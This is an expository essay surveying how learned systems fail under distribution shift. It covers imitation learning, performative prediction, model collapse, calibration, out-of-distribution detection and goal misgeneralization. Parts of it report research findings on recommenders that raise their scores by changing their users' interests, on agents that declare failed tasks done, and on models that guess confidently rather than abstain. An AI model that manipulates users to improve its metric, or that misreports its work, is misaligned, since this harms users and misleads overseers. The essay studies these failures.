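In *imitation learning*, a learner copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The training distribution therefore consists of states the expert reached, but once deployed, the learner encounters states its own actions lead to.

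Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's states. Until their first disagreement, the learner is exactly where the expert would be. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate in the states the expert reaches at that step. After that the learner may be somewhere no demonstration covered, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The extra cost is at most

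Σ_t ε_t · T = T²ε

because the ε_t average to ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, since in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is also the worst possible result over 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. The actual damage can be smaller. If the error rate is 1% at every step and no mistake can be undone, the learner is off course for about 37 steps on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It applies when the same yes-or-no value keeps repeating, so the learner copies a wrong value forward until another mistake reverses it. The expected number of mistakes is then about 29, compared with 1 if mistakes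 had no effect on later steps.

### Collecting data where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. Then the learner performs the task, while the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches. The engineer adds these labelled states to the dataset, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats the process.

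Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner performs the first t steps and the expert does the rest. Letting the learner take one more step adds cost only if it makes a mistake at that step, and then adds at most u. Over all T steps, the extra cost is at most uTε.

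If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 instead of 100. But if one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because the two error rates are measured on different states. The DAgger learner has to imitate the expert both in the expert's states and in those its earlier versions reached through mistakes. A limited program may not manage both, so its ε may be larger. DAgger also needs an expert to be available for a number of rounds roughly proportional to T.

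Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human driver, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger learner never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player got stuck when it was right next to one. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where the learner's output affects only a small part of its next input. It raised accuracy per character from 83.6% to 85.5%.

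### When errors grow more slowly or faster

The quadratic bound uses only the average error rate ε. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how much a learner loses after training on n complete demonstrations, and found that the loss often grows much more slowly than the quadratic bound.

Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's. If a policy has probability p of departing from the expert somewhere in a run, it matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n. With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 99% chance that every policy matching all the demonstrations has p below 0.019, however long the runs are. The expected cost over a run of length T is then at most 0.019T, which grows in proportion to T rather than T².

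Foster and colleagues prove more general results of this kind for the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task once they put the rewards on a common scale. The shortfall can still grow quadratically if the learner needs a separate policy for every time step, or if the expert acts partly at random and rewards add up over the run.

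The result also assumes that the expert's policy is in the set, which a limited machine may rule out. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Language models are trained to predict each token, or piece of text, from the true text before it, but when they write, they have to continue their own text. If no available model matches the target exactly, training may select one whose error over whole sequences grows with their length, even though another available model would have stayed close to the target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up errors token by token has this weakness. Another method avoids it but requires an impractical amount of computation. For one family of models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better.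 An engineer may therefore have no practical way to find a program that does well on its own outputs, even if the machine could run it.

Errors can grow faster still when actions are continuous, like the forces in a robot's joints, because a learner can't match those exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its training error, even though the systems damp out disturbances by themselves. The proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the demonstrations, and imitating the expert for one destabilises the other. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and committing to several actions at a time reduced it in simulations. The constructed problems are worst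 cases, and errors did not grow this way for Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also had continuous actions.

### Errors in long agent runs

A language model acting as an agent receives its earlier actions and their results as input. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length. The success rate fell geometrically with length, as if every step succeeded with the same probability r and a task of T steps with probability r^T. Larger models had a higher r, but it levelled off below 1. With r = 0.99 an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and with r = 0.999 it completes 90%.

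A geometric fall would occur even if agents never drifted into unfamiliar situations, as long as every step were equally hard and a single mistake spoiled the task. Agents' behavior after a mistake is better evidence of drift. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs whose outcome depended on a single first mistake. The agent never recovered in 69.5% of them and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. In 72.6% it kept going or declared the task done. But in about 43% of the failed runs, no single mistake was decisive, and the failure built up gradually.

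A long history can also be a problem in itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that web agents' success rates fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history, even though the necessary information was still available to the model. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, most runs of capable models make a profit. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that every model has some runs that go into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers, with no clear link to how full its context window is. These meltdowns look more like the worst case in imitation learning than a steady loss of reliability.

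The length of a run also depends partly on errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A graph of success rate against observed length would therefore overstate the effect of length on success.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that judges an applicant to be risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Its *performative risk* is its expected loss on that distribution:

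PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)}[ ℓ(z; θ) ]

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

Suppose the outcome is z = 1 + 0.5θ and the loss is (z − θ)² + z. The squared term penalises wrong predictions, and the other term penalises the outcome itself, as a bank loses money when borrowers default. Retraining treats the latest outcome as fixed, so it sets the new θ equal to the latest z. Starting from θ = 0, this gives:

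| Model in use (θ) | Outcome (z) | Squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 1.81 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The performative risk, 2 − 0.5θ + 0.25θ², has its minimum of 1.75 at θ = 1. Retraining happens to reach this optimum after one round and then moves away from it. Each later round makes the predictions more accurate but raises the total loss. The stable model predicts the outcome exactly, while the optimal model underestimates it by 0.5, which keeps the outcome down.

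Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if k < γ/β, where k is the Wasserstein distance the distribution moves per unit of change in θ, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in θ, and β is an upper bound on how fast the loss's gradient can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most kβ/γ. In the example, k is 0.5 and β and γ are both 2, so the distance to θ = 2 halves every round.

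If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. With z = 1 + 1.2θ, the successive models are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, growing without limit. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Stable and optimal models are close to each other if the distribution responds weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover borrowers who have learned from the bank's earlier models.

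### Raising the score by changing the users

The retraining bank doesn't exploit its influence on borrowers, because each round of retraining treats their behaviour as given. Other ways of training do exploit such influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Such a shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts.

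An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Krueger and colleagues built a test of whether such an incentive is hidden from a learning algorithm. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the squared error and removes the variance of the first number, so it lowers the total error if that variance is above 0.25.

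Ordinary gradient descent passed the test and kept its predictions close to zero, because it lowers the loss at the current step and the benefit comes one step later. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has a lower loss, so it gets copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss function had not changed.

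In another test, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1, so an agent trained only for immediate reward should always defect. Population-based training often produced agents that cooperated, and so did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, in three of five runs without any outer loop. Because the agent's move usually matched its previous one, cooperative moves tended to follow cooperative moves, and Q-learning overestimated their value. Training for immediate reward alone therefore doesn't reliably hide the incentive to increase later rewards.

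Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. The user base typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, changed the user base and users' interests faster, and changed interests more overall. But below 60% accuracy, it caused less shift than ordinary training. The simulation had these effects built in, so it shows how a training method can amplify them but not how large they are on real sites.

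Moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from its influence, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

Mingard and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer had little effect on which function a network learned, but they trained on fixed data. When a learner influences its own data, the training procedure can determine whether the learner exploits that influence, so Krueger and colleagues regard the choice of algorithm as part of specifying the task. Their argument also seems to apply to companies that test several recommenders on live users and keep the one that performs best. That selection could favour recommenders that influence users, even if each one trained only on immediate clicks.

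### Training on model outputs

Text from language models ends up on the web and in the training data of later models. *Model collapse* is the decline that can follow when each generation of models trains on the outputs of earlier ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, and a late stage, in which their outputs have little variety left.

Perdomo and colleagues' condition helps explain the decline. Suppose a model is an estimate θ of an average, and each generation trains only on n samples drawn around the previous estimate with variance σ². The data move exactly as far as θ does, so k = 1. Since γ/β is also 1, the condition for convergence narrowly fails. Every θ is stable, so nothing corrects errors. Each generation adds a sampling error with variance σ²/n, so after 100 generations the total error has variance 100σ²/n.

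Suppose instead that engineers keep all earlier data, including the original real batch. The batch added at generation t makes up 1/t of the total and contributes a variance of σ²/(nt²). These contributions always sum to less than 1.65σ²/n, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero. If engineers replace the old data but make 10% of every new batch real, the variance levels off at about 5.3σ²/n.

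Theoretical work on more realistic models reaches similar conclusions. *Position* (2025) reports proofs that expected loss grows without limit when new data replace old data, but not when data accumulate. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, but constructs artificial cases where collapse still happens arbitrarily fast. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) looks for the exact dividing line between collapse and no collapse when the data are normally distributed.

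*Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Part of the apparent conflict comes from the definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its loss is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. In the averaging example, 100 accumulated batches give an error variance of about 1.63σ²/n, while 100 real batches would give 0.01σ²/n. By this definition the accumulating model has collapsed, although its error stays bounded.

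### What "optimal for the distribution" still means

Russell and Subramanian's definition partly allows for this, because their environments respond to the agent's actions and p(E) is a probability over environments, not states. A bounded-optimal driver is therefore the best available in the states its own driving leads to. Behaviour cloning optimises agreement with the expert in the states the expert visits, so a program can be the best available by that measure and still fall off the track.

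The bank's optimal model depends on whether the environment includes the borrowers' response. If it does, the bounded-optimal model is θ = 1. If the engineer instead treats each round's cases as a fixed distribution, every retrained model is optimal for its own round, and the process ends at θ = 2.

The definition applies only if p(E) and the rules by which each environment responds stay fixed. In the mail sorter example, the program's choices don't affect the next letter. If people changed their handwriting in response to the sorter, the engineer would have to include the senders in the environment and score histories that last for years, which she would rarely have data on.

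Including users in the environment also makes influencing them a legitimate way to raise the score. A recommender that is bounded-optimal for clicks over several years will change its users' interests if that increases clicks. Because utility depends on the whole history, a designer could in principle penalize such changes, but Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to put a value on every possible side effect. They prefer to hide the incentive by choosing a suitable learning algorithm, which means deliberately training a system to score lower than it could.

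## Can a system tell when it has left its training distribution?

The simulated mail sorter can send a letter to a reject bin instead of delivering it. Russell and Subramanian give a correctly sorted letter a utility of 1 and a missorted one a utility of 0, and leave the utility of a rejection open. Suppose it is 0.6. If the sorter is right about a letter with probability p, sorting that letter has an average utility of p, so it should reject every letter for which p is below 0.6. This is known as Chow's rule.

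In the 1995 design, p is a network's average accuracy over all letters. The sorter rejects a letter only when the next one arrives before any network has finished, so it doesn't treat strange-looking letters differently. To reject the letters it is likely to misread, a sorter needs a confidence estimate for each letter, which it must also learn from training data.

Suppose a sorter gives 90% confidence for a certain kind of letter and is right about 90% of them in training. Sorting them earns an average of 0.9 each, which is 0.3 better than rejecting them. Then mail starts to arrive from a country where people write a 1 that looks like a 7 in the training data. The sorter still gives 90% confidence, but it is now right only half the time, so sorting earns an average of 0.5 per letter, which is 0.1 less than rejecting. Chow's rule still accepts these letters because it relies on the sorter's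 confidence, which is now wrong.

### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a trained system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute it. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If 600 answers at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time and 400 answers at 60% confidence are right 65% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

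A system's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not help it choose what to reject. A sorter that is right about 75% of letters and gives 75% for every one has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence gives it no basis for rejecting one letter rather than another. It earns 0.75 per letter. Another sorter with the same accuracy might give 95% for half of the letters and 55% for the other half, and be right exactly that often in each half. If it rejects the second half, at 0.6 per rejected letter, it earns 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775. For this reason many researchers prefer the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which rewards both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

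Like accuracy, both measures are averages over some distribution. The program that diagnoses pneumonia from a scanner mark is right in 95% of training cases, so it can output 95% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated on those cases. In a hospital where the mark is unrelated to pneumonia, it still outputs 95% confidence but is right half the time.

### Calibration after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images, made by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. One method was *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's output scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose that number using held-out data from the training distribution. Another was an *ensemble*,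 which here averages the probabilities from ten networks trained with different random seeds. The table gives the expected calibration error over the distorted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
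| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions, but its error grew quickly as they became stronger. The ensemble held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help at medium or strong distortions.

An ensemble helps where its members disagree, because averaging their answers lowers its confidence, but it can't help where they all make the same mistake. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models got more than 4% of the misleading passive sentences right, so an average of all 100 would still have been wrong on nearly all of them, and disagreement between the models wouldn't have revealed the errors.

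The classifiers in the 2019 study are small by current standards. Language models can state a confidence in words, and several 2026 studies have tested how accurate these statements are:

- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better.
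- *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with an average confidence of 0.838, and its calibration error was only 0.027. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave nearly the same high confidence to everything.
- Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tests and are underconfident on the easiest ones.

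The last result matters most for distribution shift, because a shift that makes the questions harder will usually make a model overconfident, even if its confidence was right on average before. Good calibration on an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on an unusual one. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 30% of Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles right, and its low calibration error elsewhere gives no reason to think its confidence would have fallen to match.

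Training can improve a model's calibration, but the improvement only partly carries over to other kinds of questions. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics problems to give better confidence estimates before and after reasoning also became better calibrated on science and trivia questions, though their calibration remained imperfect. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that overconfidence was the main failure of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model under a distribution shift.

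A calibrator can make a model's confidence scores less reliable when the data change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared several calibrators. One did very well on data like those used to fit it, but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities on a different set of mathematics problems. After a change of language, the best method cut the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08. As the paper notes, any mathematical guarantee for such methods no longer holds under a shift.

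### Answering less often

*Selective prediction* means answering only when confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those cases. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. A *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage.

Suppose a sorter puts half of its letters in a high-confidence group, 30% in a middle group and 20% in a low group. In training, it is right about 98%, 85% and 50% of them. Compare two shifts that both lower its overall accuracy to 59%. After shift A, the three groups have accuracies of 80%, 50% and 20%. After shift B, every group has an accuracy of 59%. The risks are:

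| Groups answered | Coverage | Risk in training | Risk after shift A | Risk after shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 20% | 41% |
| High and middle | 80% | 7% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 41% | 41% |

The sorter's confidence is too high after both shifts, but after shift A it still ranks the letters correctly. An engineer who noticed this could raise the threshold, have the sorter answer only the high group and earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 per letter. After shift B, no threshold does better than rejecting every letter, which earns 0.60. The engineer needs the right answers for some deployment letters to find out which shift has happened.

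Ovadia and colleagues studied something close to shift B using DNA sequences. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on sequences from those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. Every prediction about an unfamiliar class was wrong, because the classifiers could only choose among the ten they had learned.

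Language models often don't signal doubt when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models used hedges such as "I think" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A user who relied on hedges would gain little, because 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong, compared with 64.0% of hedged ones. The probability that a random wrong answer was more hedged than a random right one, counting ties as half, was 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5.

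Some prompts in the study left out what the question was about, and the models answered these wrongly 52.0% of the time. The models stated what they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The way developers test models may partly explain this behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best choice. Someone who doesn't know a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, and loses no points for being wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

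Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the remaining 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting three right. The guesser scores 73 against 70 and looks like the better model, though it has given 27 false answers. In terms of bounded optimality, the best program for such a benchmark never abstains, because the utility function gives abstaining no value.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. This is Chow's rule on a different scale. With t = 0.6, a wrong answer loses 1.5 points, and subtracting 0.6 from the mail sorter's utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, then dividing by 0.4, gives the same scores of 1, 0 and −1.5. With t = 0.5, a wrong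 answer loses 1 point, so the guesser in the example would score 46 and the other model 70.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues give a separate statistical reason why models make such errors before they are trained to do well on tests. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out the ones it hasn't learned, and the share that appear only once in the pretraining text is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter one it has never seen. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid this by saying "I don't know", but pretraining rewards it for imitating the text, which seldom says that.

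Better scoring would give models a reason to abstain, but they would still need to recognise when they should. A model trained with confidence targets learns which of the training questions it tends to get wrong. If it is 95% confident in its answers to an unfamiliar kind of question but right only half the time, then with t = 0.9 it will answer and lose an average of 4 points per question.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

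*Out-of-distribution detection* checks whether an input is unlike the training data, and the system rejects any input that is. The aim is to avoid relying on the system's confidence in its answer.

The training score doesn't measure whether a system can tell when it has left its training distribution, because a program that rejects inputs that had probability zero in training scores the same as one that answers them.

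The simplest detectors reuse a classifier and treat low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that confidence measures how strongly an input's features favour one class over the others, rather than how familiar the input is. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be very confident that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats. It may also be unsure about an ordinary photograph of an animal that could be either.

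Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. These fail if the network never learned the feature that makes the input unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and a standard distance method scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance.

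Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the features that best separated foreign images from familiar ones raised a distance method's score by more than ten points on average. But the best features for one foreign collection were poor for others, so an engineer would need to know in advance which foreign images to expect. Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, adding an "unseen" class and using larger models did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Their argument is strongest for foreign inputs that resemble the training classes.

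A more direct approach is to train a *density model*, which estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and reject inputs with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images took 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers took 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A filter that rejected low densities would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. Two other types of density model failed in the same way, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

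An input can have a high density and still be nothing like the training data. Suppose each training example consists of 1,000 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every number is 0, but practically no example lies near that point, because some of its numbers are almost always well away from 0. Data with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 lie about half as far from that point as the training examples, so they have a much higher density, although the training distribution would almost never produce them. Nalisnick and colleagues use the means and variances of the two image collections to give a similar explanation for a restricted version of their model.

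### When detection can't be learned

Better detectors might solve these problems, but some limits apply to every detector. Fang, Li and colleagues study these limits in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ordinary data, can come as close as we like to the lowest possible error, whatever foreign distribution appears. They prove that detection is not learnable without restrictions on the ordinary and foreign distributions.

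One obstacle is that an input from outside the training distribution can look the same as one from inside it. The foreign 1 that the mail sorter reads as a 7 looks like an ordinary 7, so a detector that uses only the image can't flag it without also flagging real 7s.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible even when the training distribution and the foreign inputs don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proving that it holds even if the detector can use any rule and any amount of data. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and the examples can't show whether a new input in a gap is an ordinary case that has not come up yet or a foreign one.

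Detection becomes learnable if foreign inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from every ordinary one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have properties like this, which would explain why detectors often work in practice.

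The number of examples needed can be enormous, however. To be sure that one lies within τ of every ordinary input, we could divide the space into cells of diameter τ and collect an example from each. If τ is 0.1, that takes ten cells when the inputs fill an interval of length 1, and about 10^15 when they fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Real images fill their space very unevenly, so they would need fewer examples than this method suggests, but an engineer can't tell how many fewer.

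A system can also get unfamiliar inputs right. If a sorter reads foreign handwriting correctly 90% of the time, it loses an average of 0.3 on each of those letters that a perfect novelty detector rejects. Detection is most useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare and the system usually fails on them.

### Asking for help

When an agent can't refuse to act, it may still be able to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether asking for help corrects the agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun. One agent trained with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, trained with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with random coins and could ask the expert for its next move.

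In the simplest methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which move to make. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty and set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training levels. All five improved on playing without help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the far wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, where help would have been most useful.

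They then used an anomaly detector, a separate program trained to recognise observations unlike those in training. It barely improved on the uncertainty methods when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, but it did better when applied to the agent's internal features. Neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random moments, which did significantly better than all the uncertainty methods. Some random requests come early, so the expert can steer the agent before it has passed the coin.

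To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. Engineers could not do this in practice, because they don't have the deployment levels in advance. The program that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The other saw only the agent's internal features, and it asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both did far better than every other method.

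Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's features don't represent the coin. That would fit Shah and colleagues' finding that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score. In training, the wall gave the agent all the information the coin did. A detector based on the agent's features can't register that the coin has moved if those features don't represent it. Similarly, the classifier trained without dogs had no feature that separated them from cats. Trinh and colleagues tested only one game and one training algorithm, and they didn't account for the expert's time.

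Knowing when to ask for help is harder under goal misgeneralization than under ordinary error, because an agent can be competent and sure of its next move and still have the wrong goal. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and an agent loses 1 point each time it asks for help. An agent that always runs right gets a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, so it averages 5.5 points. An expert who always reached the coin would add 4.5 points, before the deduction for asking. But the agent learned to forecast its return in levels where running right always earned 10 points, so it expects help to add nothing and does best, by that forecast, not to ask.

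The CoinRun agent gets a late warning, because reaching the wall doesn't end the level the way it always did in training. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical assistant, which books restaurants during a pandemic, might get none. The booking succeeds, Alice's friends turn up, and everything the assistant learned to check looks the same as before.

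## Does bounded optimality help to predict goal misgeneralization or hide it?

The assistant that books restaurants during a pandemic gets no warning that its goal is wrong, so its engineers would have to foresee the failure before release. Bounded optimality might help them, because it ties a system's behaviour to the machine it runs on and the situations it trained for. But it might also mislead them, because a system can be optimal in training and still have the wrong goal.

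### What follows from the definition

Russell and Subramanian define optimal programs rather than optimal actions because designers control programs, and a program needs time and memory to choose its actions. This matters for proxy goals. A perfectly rational player of CoinRun would fetch the coin even if only one training level in a million had it in an unusual place, because looking for it would take no time or memory. On a limited machine, looking for the coin uses resources that the program could use to dodge enemies.

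Let s be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and L the average score that a program pursuing the proxy loses in each of them. Let c be the average score per level that a program pursuing the intended goal gives up because of the extra computation. The intended goal gives the higher average only if

sL > c

In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right loses about 4.5 of the 10 points in a level with a randomly placed coin. If looking for the coin carried a penalty of 0.09 points per level, an agent that looks for it would tie with one that always runs right when 2% of levels had randomly placed coins. If the penalty were 0.45 points, they would tie at 10%.

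So an engineer should expect proxy goals more often when the intended goal takes a lot of computation. She should also expect a program to neglect rare cases even if each one matters a lot. A faster machine lowers c, so it could correct the goal without any change to the training data. The grid-world experiments roughly fit these predictions, since domain randomization stopped failing at a share of about 1% in one world and 10% in the other two. But nobody measured c, so nobody could have used the inequality to predict those numbers.

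### Optimality as a baseline

Optimality can also be useful when a system falls short of it. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends this use in the study of human thought. Researchers work out the best possible behaviour, compare it with what people do, and look for the cause of the difference. They add that cause to the model, work out the new optimum and compare again. Astronomers did something similar with Newton's law of gravity. After accounting for a subtle interaction between Jupiter and Saturn, they could see that Uranus still strayed from its calculated orbit, which led them to discover Neptune in 1846.

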